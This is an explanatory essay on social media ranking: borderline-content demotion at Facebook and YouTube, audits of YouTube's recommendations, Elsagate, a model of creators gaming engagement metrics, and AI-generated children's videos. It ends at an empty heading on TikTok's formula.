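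thezvi proposes having Grok read each reply and judge whether the person was glad to have seen the post. X could then reward posts for welcome replies and penalize them for hostile ones. This would deal with the ambiguity of replies more directly than a boost for friends does, though it would also penalize accurate news that upsets people.

### Re-ranking by values and by hostility

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tried ranking posts on X by the same 19 values that Epstein's study used. A language model labels the values that each post expresses, the user gives each value a positive or negative weight, and the system combines the two into a score. The score is still a value function, but the user sets the weights, and they apply to what a post expresses instead of how people will react to it.

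The researchers ran two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. In the first, they derived the weights from a questionnaire. In the second, participants adjusted the controls themselves and watched their feeds change. Each participant then saw a value-ranked version of their own feed beside X's ranking, without labels, and tried to identify which was which. Participants could tell the two apart, but this was harder when they had adjusted several values at once.

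Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average Kendall's tau between the new order and X's was 0.06. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A tau of 0.06 means the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. X's order therefore contained almost no information about which posts expressed the values people had asked for. The experiments tested whether people could recognize their chosen values, which is easier to achieve than making them happier with the feed or getting them to keep using it for a month.

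A feed built on a person's own values could become an echo chamber, a prospect Epstein called "very scary and dark" when 404 Media asked about it. Milli and colleagues found a possible way around this in a simulation. They ranked posts by the user's own ratings and considered out-group animosity only to break ties, putting posts without it first. The resulting feeds contained much less hostility than either of Twitter's feeds, without the increase in posts from the reader's own side.

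Nobody scrolled through those simulated feeds, so the result can't show whether people would have used Twitter less. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite early evidence from a related approach, in which researchers moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes down the feed and found no measurable loss of engagement.

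## Borderline content and its demotion

Moving hostile posts down the feed, as those researchers did, is a form of demotion. Facebook and YouTube adopted it on a far larger scale in 2018 and 2019 for borderline content, meaning posts and videos that come close to breaking their rules but don't. Mark Zuckerberg gave Facebook's reasons in a November 2018 note, preserved in the files of the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). Facebook's research suggested that "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", people engage more, on average, with content that gets close to the line, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it.

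### A penalty that grows towards the line

Zuckerberg illustrated the note with two graphs. According to Social Media Today, the first shows a post's reach rising as it approaches the line, and the second shows reach falling, which is what Facebook wanted. The note gives no figures for either curve, so the numbers below are invented. For each of four posts, they show the predicted engagement per 100 viewers and the score the post would get under two kinds of penalty.

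| Post | No penalty | Flat penalty | Growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the line | 10 | 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Halfway | 12 | 12 | 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 |
| Close | 16 | 16 × 0.5 = 8 | 16 × 0.5 = 8 |
| Almost touching | 26 | 26 × 0.5 = 13 | 26 × 0.2 = 5.2 |

Without a penalty, the most provocative post scores highest. The flat penalty doesn't change this, because half of 26 is still more than any other post scores. The growing penalty reverses the order, but only because the multiplier falls faster than engagement rises. Engagement grows by 63 percent between "close" and "almost touching", so the multiplier has to drop from 0.5 to below 0.31 for the score to fall. Zuckerberg wanted to change what people post as well as what they see, since a publisher who loses reach by being provocative has a reason to stop.

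He considered moving the line to ban more posts. In the example, banning posts that almost touch the line would remove the worst ones and cut the largest reward from 26 to 16. But a close post would still get a larger reward than a mild one, so publishers would still gain by being provocative. Facebook could move the line again, with the same result, and each move would remove posts that more people consider legitimate. The problem could be worse than in the example. If people are attracted partly by what feels nearly forbidden, close posts would become more engaging once they were the most daring ones allowed.

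Zuckerberg wrote that the pattern held for almost every category of content, including photos just short of nudity and offensive posts just short of hate speech. Facebook's priorities, however, were clickbait and misinformation. Zuckerberg also wanted to apply the penalty to the groups and pages that Facebook recommends.

To use such a penalty, Facebook has to estimate how close a post is to the line, which is harder than deciding whether the post has crossed it. Even the easier task was difficult in 2018. Of the content Facebook removed, its software found 96 percent of the nudity before any user reported it, but only 52 percent of the hate speech. For some types of content, human reviewers were wrong more than one time in ten. In April 2019, Facebook's *People, Publishers, the Community* said the company was still "working to understand" borderline content.

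### YouTube's version

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were videos that promote a phony miracle cure, claim the Earth is flat, or make blatantly false claims about the 9/11 attacks. It expected the change to affect less than 1 percent of the site's content. People could still find the videos through search, and YouTube might still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

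The process starts with the evaluators who also rate news and information for YouTube. For borderline content, they judge whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, deceptive, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, each evaluated video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors assess claims about medical treatments. Gizmodo identified the evaluators' guidelines as Google's manual of more than 160 pages for people who rate its search results.

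YouTube uses a classifier trained on the evaluators' consensus to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, and demotes any video the classifier labels borderline. The classifier's score estimates how likely a video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation, not how close the video is to breaking a rule, so YouTube's demotion does not quite follow the curve that Zuckerberg described.

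YouTube began by demoting a small set of videos in the United States, made more than 30 changes during 2019, and had extended the system to every market where it operates by March 2021. In June 2019 it reported that watch time from recommendations of borderline videos had fallen by more than half, and in December it reported a fall of 70 percent. The 70 percent figure compares four weeks in September and October with January, when the demotions began. It covers only recommendations in the United States for channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to.

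A 70 percent fall in one source of viewing can mean a much smaller fall overall. Suppose people watched 100 hours of borderline video in January, 40 of them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. If that source falls to 12 hours and the other 60 hours stay the same, the total is 72, a drop of 28 percent. The 70 percent figure also depends on YouTube's classifier, because YouTube neither demotes nor counts the borderline videos that the classifier misses.

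In 2021 YouTube set a goal of keeping recommendation-driven views of borderline content below 0.5 percent of all views. A leaflet for the public limits the goal to recommendations from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to, which would make it easier to meet. YouTube had said in 2019 that borderline content made up a fraction of 1 percent of US viewing, less than meditation videos, though half a percent of a billion hours of viewing a day is five million hours.

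### Whether borderline content is more engaging

Facebook and YouTube disagreed about why demotion was needed. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that YouTube had not seen evidence that borderline content was more engaging on average than other types, and that flat-earth videos got far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. Neal Mohan, YouTube's product chief, had already denied that extreme content produced more engagement. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid doubted this in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020), partly because Zuckerberg had reported the opposite. Facebook repeated the claim in 2019, when one of its operations specialists told an audience at its headquarters that content gets "more and more engagement" as it nears the line, the Daily Herald reported.

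Both companies could be right if they were averaging different things. Views per video depend on how often YouTube shows the video, whereas Zuckerberg's claim is about how people respond once they see a post. If YouTube showed a flat-earth video 1,000 times and got 80 views, and showed an astronomy video 100,000 times and got 5,000 views, the astronomy video would have over 60 times as many views, but the flat-earth video would be more engaging per showing, at 8 percent against 5 percent. By 2021 YouTube had also been demoting flat-earth videos for two years, which would lower their views regardless of how engaging people found them.

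An average over all viewers can also hide a keen minority. If 2 percent of people would watch a conspiracy video for 20 minutes and everyone else would leave after one minute, the average watch time is only 1.4 minutes, but a personalized ranker can still find the 2 percent.

The companies also defined borderline content differently. Facebook's category included suggestive photos and clickbait. YouTube had built separate classifiers for racy and violent videos in 2011 and begun demoting tabloid-style ones in 2015, so its later statements were mainly about misinformation. Their engagement metrics differed too. Facebook counted comments and shares, which take seconds, while YouTube counted minutes of viewing. Someone might share an outrageous claim after reading one line, but not want to watch an hour-long lecture on it.

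Other evidence from Facebook fits Zuckerberg's claim. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal analysis from 2019, in which Facebook's own scoring was more likely to rate posts as low quality if they had higher predicted engagement. In another, users more often called the posts with the widest reach "bad for the world". But when researchers put users on chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. The ordinary feeds already demoted such sources, so this result may reflect the demotions more than the ranking by engagement.

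YouTube's flat-earth comparison therefore doesn't refute Zuckerberg's claim. But he published no data with his graphs, and a pattern in Facebook's comments and shares may not hold for YouTube's watch time. Either company could test the claim by showing randomly chosen users content at different distances from the line for prohibited content and comparing engagement per showing.

### What YouTube recommended before and after 2019

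Faddoul and colleagues began collecting YouTube's recommendations in October 2018, three months before the announcement. Every day until February 2020, their software opened the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels, without logging in, and recorded the first 20 recommendations. A classifier then used the transcripts, titles and comments of the day's 1,000 most recommended videos to estimate how likely each was to promote conspiracy theories. In tests, 78 percent of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial.

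The share of recommendations leading to conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10 percent around the end of 2018, then fell steadily from April 2019 to a low of 3 percent in June. This broadly agrees with the 70 percent fall YouTube reported, but YouTube measured from near the peak, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. When Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to recommendations that appeared beside popular videos, the share rose again after May 2019. By February 2020 it was only 40 percent lower than at the time of the announcement.

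YouTube seems to have chosen what to demote mostly by channel. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20 percent of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5 percent. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5 percent to 25 percent. Most of these five mixed legitimate videos with conspiratorial ones. The researchers found few recommendations for videos on the subjects YouTube had named (flat earth, miracle cures and 9/11) but many for videos on other subjects, such as QAnon, a theory about a secret cabal in government. They suggest that creators may have learned to avoid demotion, that YouTube may have been automating a manual process, or that it may have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell.

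Demotion on YouTube may also have reduced sharing elsewhere. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) compared links posted on Twitter and Reddit before and after the announcement. Links to conspiracy videos and to videos from a list of politically extreme channels declined on both sites. But on Reddit, people shared more videos from channels that specialize in conspiracy theories, possibly because milder videos from those channels escaped demotion. YouTube does not reveal which videos it demotes, so the researchers had to infer which ones were demoted from other people's audits. Other events in early 2019 could also have contributed to the changes.

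These studies measured recommendations and links, not what people watched. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020, along with the recommendations YouTube showed them. They used lists compiled by experts to identify extremist channels, such as those run by white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The podcaster Joe Rogan's was the most prominent alternative channel.

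| | Alternative channels | Extremist channels |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who watched any video | 15% | 6% |
| Participants who accounted for 80% of viewing time | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Views from subscribers to that channel | 60.8% | 54.7% |
| Views from subscribers to any channel of that type | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| Views that followed a visit to another site | 52.4% | 46.6% |

Most views of alternative videos came from people who followed an alternative channel, even though most people who watched any such video did not. About half of the views came through other sites, only somewhat more than the 41.7 percent for mainstream news channels. People who had expressed more hostility towards women in a 2018 survey spent more time on both alternative and extremist channels.

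Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit holes", in which someone follows a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to 3 percent of participants and in 0.01 percent of video visits. The researchers regard these figures as a lower bound, and even a small percentage could mean many people on a service of YouTube's size.

The study does not establish that demotion made rabbit holes rare, because it has no data from before 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found little evidence that recommendations drove attention to radical content, according to Tech Policy Press, and Chen and colleagues note that the browsing data in that research covered 2016 to 2019. This suggests that rabbit holes may already have been rare before the demotions, although the data did not include the recommendations people saw. Some of the subscribers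 may also have discovered extreme channels through recommendations before 2019. YouTube's policy does little about their viewing now, since it allows recommendations to subscribers.

Audits have given less reassuring results. In these experiments, software watches chosen videos and records what YouTube suggests next. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) repeated an earlier audit and found that recommendations on 9/11 and vaccination had shifted towards videos promoting conspiracy theories. Some changes had nothing to do with ranking. For example, searches for "chemtrails", the theory that aircraft secretly spray chemicals, returned videos about a Lana Del Rey song with that word in its title. Another large audit found that following recommendations led to more extreme content, according to Tech Policy Press. In its review of earlier audits, *Assessing enactment of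 content regulation policies* (2023) reports that recommended channels led towards extremism, while recommended videos led back to mainstream news.

Software that clicks on every suggestion can show what YouTube recommends, but not which recommendations people would follow. One researcher told The Markup that such programs often lack the history of a real account, and that there was no evidence that everyone on YouTube falls into a rabbit hole. Viewing histories, as Brookings points out, mix what people want with what YouTube supplies. The two kinds of result are compatible, because YouTube could do much to keep people watching extreme videos while leading few newcomers to them. In Chen's data, 41 percent of the recommendations beside an extremist channel's video led to another extremist channel's video, but very few recommendations for such videos appeared beside ordinary ones.

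### Looser rules from 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg said Meta's moderation had reached the point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship", as Hendrix (2025) reported. Meta would replace its US fact-checkers with notes written by users and drop some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. It would also limit its automatic filters to illegal and severe violations and require more confidence before removing a post. Zuckerberg acknowledged that "we're gonna catch less bad stuff", according to Grabien's *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Changes to Meta’s Censorship and Misinformation Policies*.

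Most of these changes concern removal, but they also affect demotion. Facebook had been demoting articles that fact-checkers rated false, so ending the US programme took away one reason for demoting posts. Relaxing the rules also moves the line outwards. If Zuckerberg was right in 2018, the posts just inside the new line will be the most engaging, and they will be more provocative than those just inside the old one. Daring Fireball (2025) observed that Meta had previously chosen to avoid controversial content "even at the cost of engagement".

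Meta still demotes borderline content, but not for everyone. In 2018 Zuckerberg planned to show people less of it unless they chose otherwise. Under its *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, Meta makes it less visible "for those who prefer not to see it". This respects differences in taste but weakens the incentive that the penalty was meant to create. If the growing penalty in the earlier example applied to only half the audience, the post that almost touches the line would score 15.6 on average, and the mild post would score 10. If Meta infers people's preferences from their engagement, the demotion will also do little for those who click on such posts and dislike them afterwards.

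YouTube relaxed its removal rules in December 2024 without announcing the change. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the training material for moderators. Moderators had been removing videos of public interest if a quarter of the content broke the rules, but were now supposed to allow up to half. One video they left up wrongly claimed that Covid vaccines alter people's genes. In another, which was more than three hours long, a commentator imagined South Korea's former president in a guillotine. The article covers only removal, so it is unclear whether YouTube demoted these videos.

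There is little evidence yet of the looser rules' effects. YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hate and abuse in the first three months of 2025, 22 percent more than a year earlier, but that number also depends on how many such videos people upload. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, warned that many of the roughly 277 million items Meta had been removing each year could now stay up, but this is a prediction about what Meta will allow and doesn't measure what people see. A better test would be whether borderline and rule-breaking content has gained a larger share of views since the changes.

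### Demotion without notice or appeal

Critics have objected from the start that demotion lets a company suppress lawful speech without answering for it. *YouTube attempts to improve recommendations by burying controversial, borderline content* (Holtvluwer, 2019) argued that without clear standards, YouTube would slowly push unconventional voices out of public debate. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We don't determine what is borderline under our policies", and pointed to the evaluators. But YouTube chose the guidelines, trained the classifier and decided what to do with the classifier's scores.

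Errors make the objection more serious. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 videos are borderline, and that a classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It then demotes 99 videos by mistake and only 90 correctly. Videos that debunk conspiracy theories are at particular risk because they use the same vocabulary as videos that promote them, and Faddoul's classifier sometimes labeled them as conspiratorial. A creator will notice when a video is removed and can complain, but may attribute a demotion that halves its audience to a lack of interest.

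In reply, defenders of demotion can point out that every ranking gives some posts less reach than others, and that nobody has a right to a recommendation. An engagement ranker already favours some speech, even though nobody chose that speech for its merits. When the platform misjudges a video, demotion also does less damage than removal because subscribers can still find it. Goodrow's related reason for not removing borderline videos was that misinformation changes quickly and people often disagree about what it is. Buntain and colleagues think demotion could be a workable way to protect free speech while limiting the spread of harmful videos, but they warn that secrecy will increase suspicions of censorship.

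This reply justifies demotions but doesn't explain why creators shouldn't know about them. Published guidelines are a partial answer. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* describes Facebook's as a high-level outline, so a publisher can't use them to find out what happened to a particular post. FIRE, an American free-speech group, wants rules on political speech to be narrow, well defined and consistently enforced. Meta's independent Oversight Board can overrule the company, but according to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, its binding decisions cover whether content stays up or comes down. Its wider policy recommendations are not binding, although Meta has implemented 75 percent of them.

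Platforms have a good reason to keep a classifier's cues secret, because creators who knew them could reword a title to get past it. Platforms might also cite evasion as a reason to hide the penalty itself, but that reason is weaker. Creators who know where a flat penalty starts can stop just short of it, but if they know that the penalty grows all the way to the line, the obvious way to gain reach is to move further from the line.

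In October 2026 YouTube extended demotion to Shorts (its short videos) that are copied from other people and re-uploaded. Romero (2026), in *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content*, reports that the company wants to "focus on originality". The rule raises the same problem of accountability, although it does not concern political opinion. According to Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, YouTube gave no start date, no recovery period for channels, and no screen where owners could check whether the demotion applied.

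## How creators adapt to ranking, and the Elsagate videos

People re-upload other creators' Shorts because copying a popular clip takes much less work than filming one, and the copy may get just as many views until YouTube intervenes. Creators act as a second optimizer because they see which existing videos the ranker selects and make more of that kind. The pool of videos can therefore change even if the ranker stays the same.

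Suppose 5 percent of a site's videos contain padding, and the ranker gives each one twice as many views as an ordinary video. If creators divide each month's new videos between the two kinds in proportion to the previous month's views, padded videos make up 9.5 percent of uploads after one month, 17 percent after two and 63 percent after five. An A/B test of the ranker would miss this shift, as with Facebook's 2018 change.

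Creators respond to pay as well as to ranking. YouTube allows ads in the middle of a video only above a minimum length, which it cut from ten minutes to eight in 2020, so a creator with a seven-minute video has a reason to lengthen it. Other adjustments take seconds, such as adding a misleading thumbnail or writing a post on X to attract replies. Immorlica and colleagues give the example of a metric that counts every repost equally, with or without an added comment. A creator can raise it by spending hours checking facts or by inserting a few offensive words that people will repost to attack.

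### A model of competing creators

In the model that Immorlica and colleagues built, each creator makes one item and chooses how much to put into quality (Q), which users like, and into tricks (G), which raise engagement but make the item worse for users. In a simple version,

engagement = Q + G

user's benefit = a + Q − G/t

creator's cost = Q + cG

Here a is the benefit of an item made with no effort, t is the user's tolerance of tricks, and c, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the cost of tricks relative to the cost of quality. Users refuse any item with a negative benefit. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement among the rest, and that item's creator earns 1. Every creator bears the cost of making an item, whether or not anyone sees it.

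With two creators, a and t both equal to 1, and free tricks (c = 0), each creator adds tricks until the user is about to refuse, which happens at G = 1 + Q. Any further tricks must be offset by more quality, so the creator with the higher quality wins. Neither can settle on a fixed quality, because the other could win by going slightly higher. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1. A creator who picks 0.6 wins 60 percent of the time and pays 0.6, so no choice does better than any other. The winning item has an average quality of 0.67 but is worth nothing to the user, because the tricks cancel the benefit.

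The table compares this outcome with three others, using the same values of a and t.

| What the platform ranks by | Average quality | Average tricks | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, free tricks | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, tricks at half the price of quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the platform picks at random from the items that users would accept, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances. Both creators therefore make no effort, and the user gets an effortless item, which is worth 1. Ranking by engagement leaves the user worse off than random selection because competition between creators eliminates the user's benefit. This result requires effortless items to have positive value, a. If a is zero or less, both rules leave users with nothing.

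Making tricks take more effort lowers the quality that users see. Even when tricks take half as much effort as quality, they are the easier way to raise engagement, so creators use them first and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their metrics, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. But in this example the extra quality doesn't help users, because creators use it to offset more tricks.

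The results also depend on how much users differ in their tolerance of tricks. If tolerance varies widely, creators aim at separate groups, compete less and invest little in quality. Engagement ranking can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. If there are two groups with fairly similar tolerance, engagement ranking can serve users better than choosing content at random.

Immorlica and colleagues tested the prediction that tricks and quality are positively correlated, using data from Milli's audit of Twitter. They measured tricks by the author's anger and quality by the post's likes, and found a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed. This is weak support because likes are themselves a form of engagement, and anger may attract them without the post being any better.

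In the model, creators invest in quality only because users can refuse a bad item. If users couldn't, creators would spend everything on tricks, which produce more engagement for the same money. An adult can usually refuse a video after a few seconds, but a two-year-old may be unable to judge it or find a better one.

### The Elsagate videos

In 2017 journalists and parents reported that YouTube was offering small children videos in which familiar characters appeared in violent, sexual or frightening scenes. The affair became known as Elsagate, after Elsa from the film *Frozen*. *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026) describes thousands of these videos on YouTube and YouTube Kids, the company's app for children. Tags such as "education" and "fun" helped the videos get past the filters.

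The titles often resembled strings of search terms. In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) extracted phrases such as "frozen elsa spiderman pranks" and "minnie mickey pregnancy" from titles that Reddit users had collected. Many of the videos also had innocent thumbnails. A child who started with an ordinary cartoon could reach one of them without choosing it, because autoplay could start the next suggested video.

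Some of the channels were very large. On Toy Freaks, a father filmed his two daughters in gross-out scenes that many viewers found disturbing. The channel had 10.5 million subscribers and 6.9 billion views before YouTube closed it in November 2017. View counts don't show how many viewers were small children.

There were also rumours online that a network of child abusers was behind the Elsagate videos, or that garbled comments under them were coded messages. The videos' existence and popularity are not evidence of either, and advertising money is a simpler explanation. Papadamou and colleagues suspected that uploaders had faked likes, because disturbing videos had a higher ratio of likes to dislikes than suitable ones. They did not trace any fake accounts.

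They also found that among the videos connected with Elsagate, suitable ones had substantially more views than disturbing ones. This is evidence against the idea that YouTube's ranker promoted videos because they contained disturbing scenes. Uploaders seem to have benefited mainly from making videos that resembled popular cartoons closely enough to appear beside them.

Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Gioino that YouTube removed 150,000 videos and several hundred channels in response.

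### How likely a child was to find one

Papadamou and colleagues collected more than 800,000 videos by searching for children's subjects, sampling random and popular videos, and following YouTube's recommendations. Two of the researchers and one of 76 students labelled each video in a smaller set, and each video received the label that the majority chose. The researchers dropped the 4 percent for which all three chose different labels, which left 4,797 videos.

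| Label | Meaning | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Appropriate for ages 1 to 5 and of interest to them | 1,513 |
| Disturbing | Aimed at that age group, but with sexual, violent or frightening content | 929 |
| Restricted | Unsuitable for under-17s and not aimed at small children | 419 |
| Irrelevant | Harmless, but made for older viewers | 1,936 |

"Disturbing" is a broad category that includes scenes of injections or insect attacks, and anything aimed at small children that would get a film rating of PG or above. Agreement among the labellers was only moderate.

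The researchers then trained a classifier on titles, tags, thumbnails and statistics such as likes. With four labels to choose from, it was right 64 percent of the time. When they merged the labels into "appropriate" and "inappropriate", accuracy rose to 84.3 percent, though always answering "appropriate" would have been right 72 percent of the time. Titles and tags helped little because disturbing videos used the same ones as suitable videos.

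Software simulated a child browsing by searching for a children's subject, opening one of the top ten results at random, and following random recommendations for ten steps. It repeated this walk 100 times for each search phrase. When the phrases came from Elsagate titles with the inappropriate words removed, 3.5 percent of the walks reached at least one video that the classifier labeled inappropriate, compared with 1.3 percent for other children's phrases.

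These figures may be much too low. The classifier flagged 338 videos during the walks, and a manual check found that 84.6 percent of them were disturbing. But the researchers also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos it had not flagged, and 1.6 percent of those were disturbing too. At that rate, the classifier missed about ten disturbing videos for each one it caught. If the missed videos were spread evenly, about 15 percent of ten-video walks would include one. These estimates are very rough because they rest on only about five disturbing videos in the sample of 300.

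Search results also led to the videos. Of the walks that began with Peppa Pig, 2.9 percent reached a flagged video, including 2.3 percent that did so at the first step. Improving search results might therefore have helped more than changing later recommendations. The study covers YouTube but not YouTube Kids. Its software clicked at random, but children don't, and a bright thumbnail with a familiar face could lead them to these videos more often.

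By May 2019, 20.5 percent of the disturbing videos had gone offline, compared with 9.65 percent of the suitable ones, though uploaders may have deleted some of these themselves. The disturbing videos were 942 days old on average, so YouTube had had plenty of time to find them. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) reports that some examples were still available in May 2022.

### New rules for children's videos

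YouTube's next large changes came from concerns about predators and privacy. In February 2019 it switched off comments on most videos featuring young children, after reports that predators were using the comments. That September, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission and New York's attorney general that YouTube had collected children's personal data without their parents' consent.

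Under the settlement, creators have to say whether their videos are made for children. Since January 2020, YouTube has treated anyone watching a video marked as made for children as a child. It limits the data it collects, shows no personalized ads, and turns off comments. These limits reduced what a children's video could earn, but they applied to careful and careless creators alike, so they did little to change which of the two earned more.

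YouTube's later quality principles for children's content address that problem more directly. They favour videos that encourage curiosity, creativity or kindness, and discourage those that only pretend to be educational or use children's characters in strange ways. In 2021 YouTube said that channels with mostly low-quality children's videos could lose their advertising revenue. According to its list of policy updates, in March 2026 it also barred ads on shocking content that shows young-looking subjects in distress, "whether human or non-human", which covers cartoon characters as well as children.

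### Mass-produced AI video

By then the main worry was AI "slop", low-quality videos that people mass-produce with AI. In a discussion published by Brookings (2026), a researcher whose lab rates the videos toddlers watch described tutorials that teach people to use AI to make money from children's attention. The lab had seen vacuous computer-made cartoons before, but some of the new ones were nonsensical. Newser's *Kids Are Watching AI Misinfo 'at an Industrial Scale'* (2026) mentions a song about riding in a car that tells children "red means stop, and green means right".

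The channel behind such videos posted more than 10,000 of them in seven months, or nearly 50 a day. At that rate, fifteen channels would post as many videos in seven months as YouTube reportedly removed after Elsagate.

The New York Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube had recommended to young children, in an investigation that The Star reprinted as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026). In one 15-minute session that began with a video from the popular channel CoComelon, more than 40 percent of the Shorts appeared to contain AI-generated images. A single session is weak evidence of what a typical child sees. One creator in Pakistan, who makes AI sing-along videos full-time, told the Times that television and other children's channels also rely heavily on visual effects. That is a fair point about flashy images, but it doesn't justify a channel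 claiming to be educational when it teaches nothing.

*Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports wider estimates from Kapwing, a video-software company. Kapwing found that more than 20 percent of the videos YouTube showed to new users were slop. YouTube knows almost nothing about new users, so people with a viewing history may see less of it. Among 15,000 leading channels, 278, or less than 2 percent, posted only AI-generated videos. Together, these channels had more than 63 billion views and might have been earning $117 million a year, or about $420,000 each.

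In April 2026 Fairplay sent YouTube a letter, backed by more than 200 organizations and experts, asking it to label all AI-generated videos, ban them from YouTube Kids and stop recommending them to anyone under 18. A spokesperson told Gioino that YouTube already limited AI content in the Kids app to "a small set of high-quality channels" and was developing labels for it. Yet the Times had found three hyperrealistic AI videos in the app, and YouTube removed them after reporters pointed them out. At the time of that investigation, YouTube required labels on realistic AI videos but not on animated ones for children.

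### Taking away the money

YouTube has mostly tried to make slop unprofitable. In July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content", though YouTube notes that mass-produced videos had never qualified for advertising revenue. In January 2026 it went further and closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026).

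More detailed rules took effect on 16 July 2026. According to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026), they restrict payment for repetitive videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and AI avatars that discuss sensitive topics, but do not ban AI videos. YouTube's examples of repetitive content, listed by Tubefilter, include repeatedly putting characters in the same situation with the same result. Strict enforcement could restrict payment for good toddler programmes, since deliberate repetition can help small children remember. YouTube also stopped paying for AI-generated music in December, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*.

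The company is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video seems like AI slop. Constantin reports doubts about its accuracy. She also reports complaints that the crackdown has hurt people who make their own videos but never appear on camera. The survey is least useful for the youngest viewers, because toddlers can't answer it and their parents may not have seen the video.

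### Whether cheap generation strengthens the second optimizer

Cheap production makes it worthwhile to post videos that hardly anyone wants. Suppose one video in 1,000 becomes a hit and earns $500, while the rest earn nothing. The average is 50 cents a video, so making them would lose money at $40 each but be very profitable at 10 cents each. A creator who posts thousands also learns quickly which ones rank well and can make more like them. The ranker also has more videos to choose from, and if more appealing videos tend to be worse for viewers, a larger pool makes the top-ranked video worse for them.

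AI can also lower the cost of making good videos. On an average day in December 2025, more than a million channels used YouTube's own AI creation tools. In the example from Immorlica and colleagues' model where tricks cost half as much as quality, halving every cost raises average quality from 0.14 to 0.56. But the user's benefit falls from 0.08 to 0.02, because creators put the savings into competing harder, and their tricks increase by more than their quality. The model limits each creator to one item, so it leaves out the advantage of posting 50 a day.

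The evidence supports the claim about volume better than the claim about harm. Kapwing's figures and the Times investigation describe how much AI video there was at a single point in time. They don't show whether viewers' ratings have fallen along with production costs, or how much of the slop replaced bad videos that people used to make by hand.

Low production costs make demotion a weaker deterrent. If a video costs 10 cents to make and earns 50 cents, YouTube would have to cut its views by 80 percent to remove the profit. For a hand-made video that costs $40 and earns $50, a cut of 20 percent is enough. If YouTube demoted hand-made videos by mistake, their creator would have to give up at a much smaller cut in views than a slop channel would.

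## Short video, compulsive use and the evidence from lawsuits

Many of the AI-made videos that the New York Times found in children's recommendations were Shorts, YouTube's version of the format that made TikTok popular. A short-video app fills the screen with one clip, plays it automatically and brings up another when the user swipes. This design gives a ranker more to learn from than a list of thumbnails. American families and states also cite the design in lawsuits that accuse platforms of encouraging children to use them compulsively, meaning more than the children want to and in ways they find hard to stop.

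### A signal every few seconds

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds, and spends 1.8 hours on the app, an average of about 16 seconds per video. The app records how long the user stays on each video, so it learns from the 280 that the user leaves within five seconds as well as from the 120 watched for longer. On YouTube's home page, by contrast, someone who doesn't click on a thumbnail may have rejected the video or may not have noticed it.

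These apps also depend little on whom a user follows. The Chinese app narrows billions of videos to several million candidates and scores them for each user. A new user who follows nobody and watches one video every 16 seconds gives it about 225 reactions in the first hour. Short video therefore strengthens optimization by giving the ranker better data for its predictions, more candidates, and control of nearly everything the user sees. But the extra data still don't record whether people are glad they watched.

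### TikTok's formula

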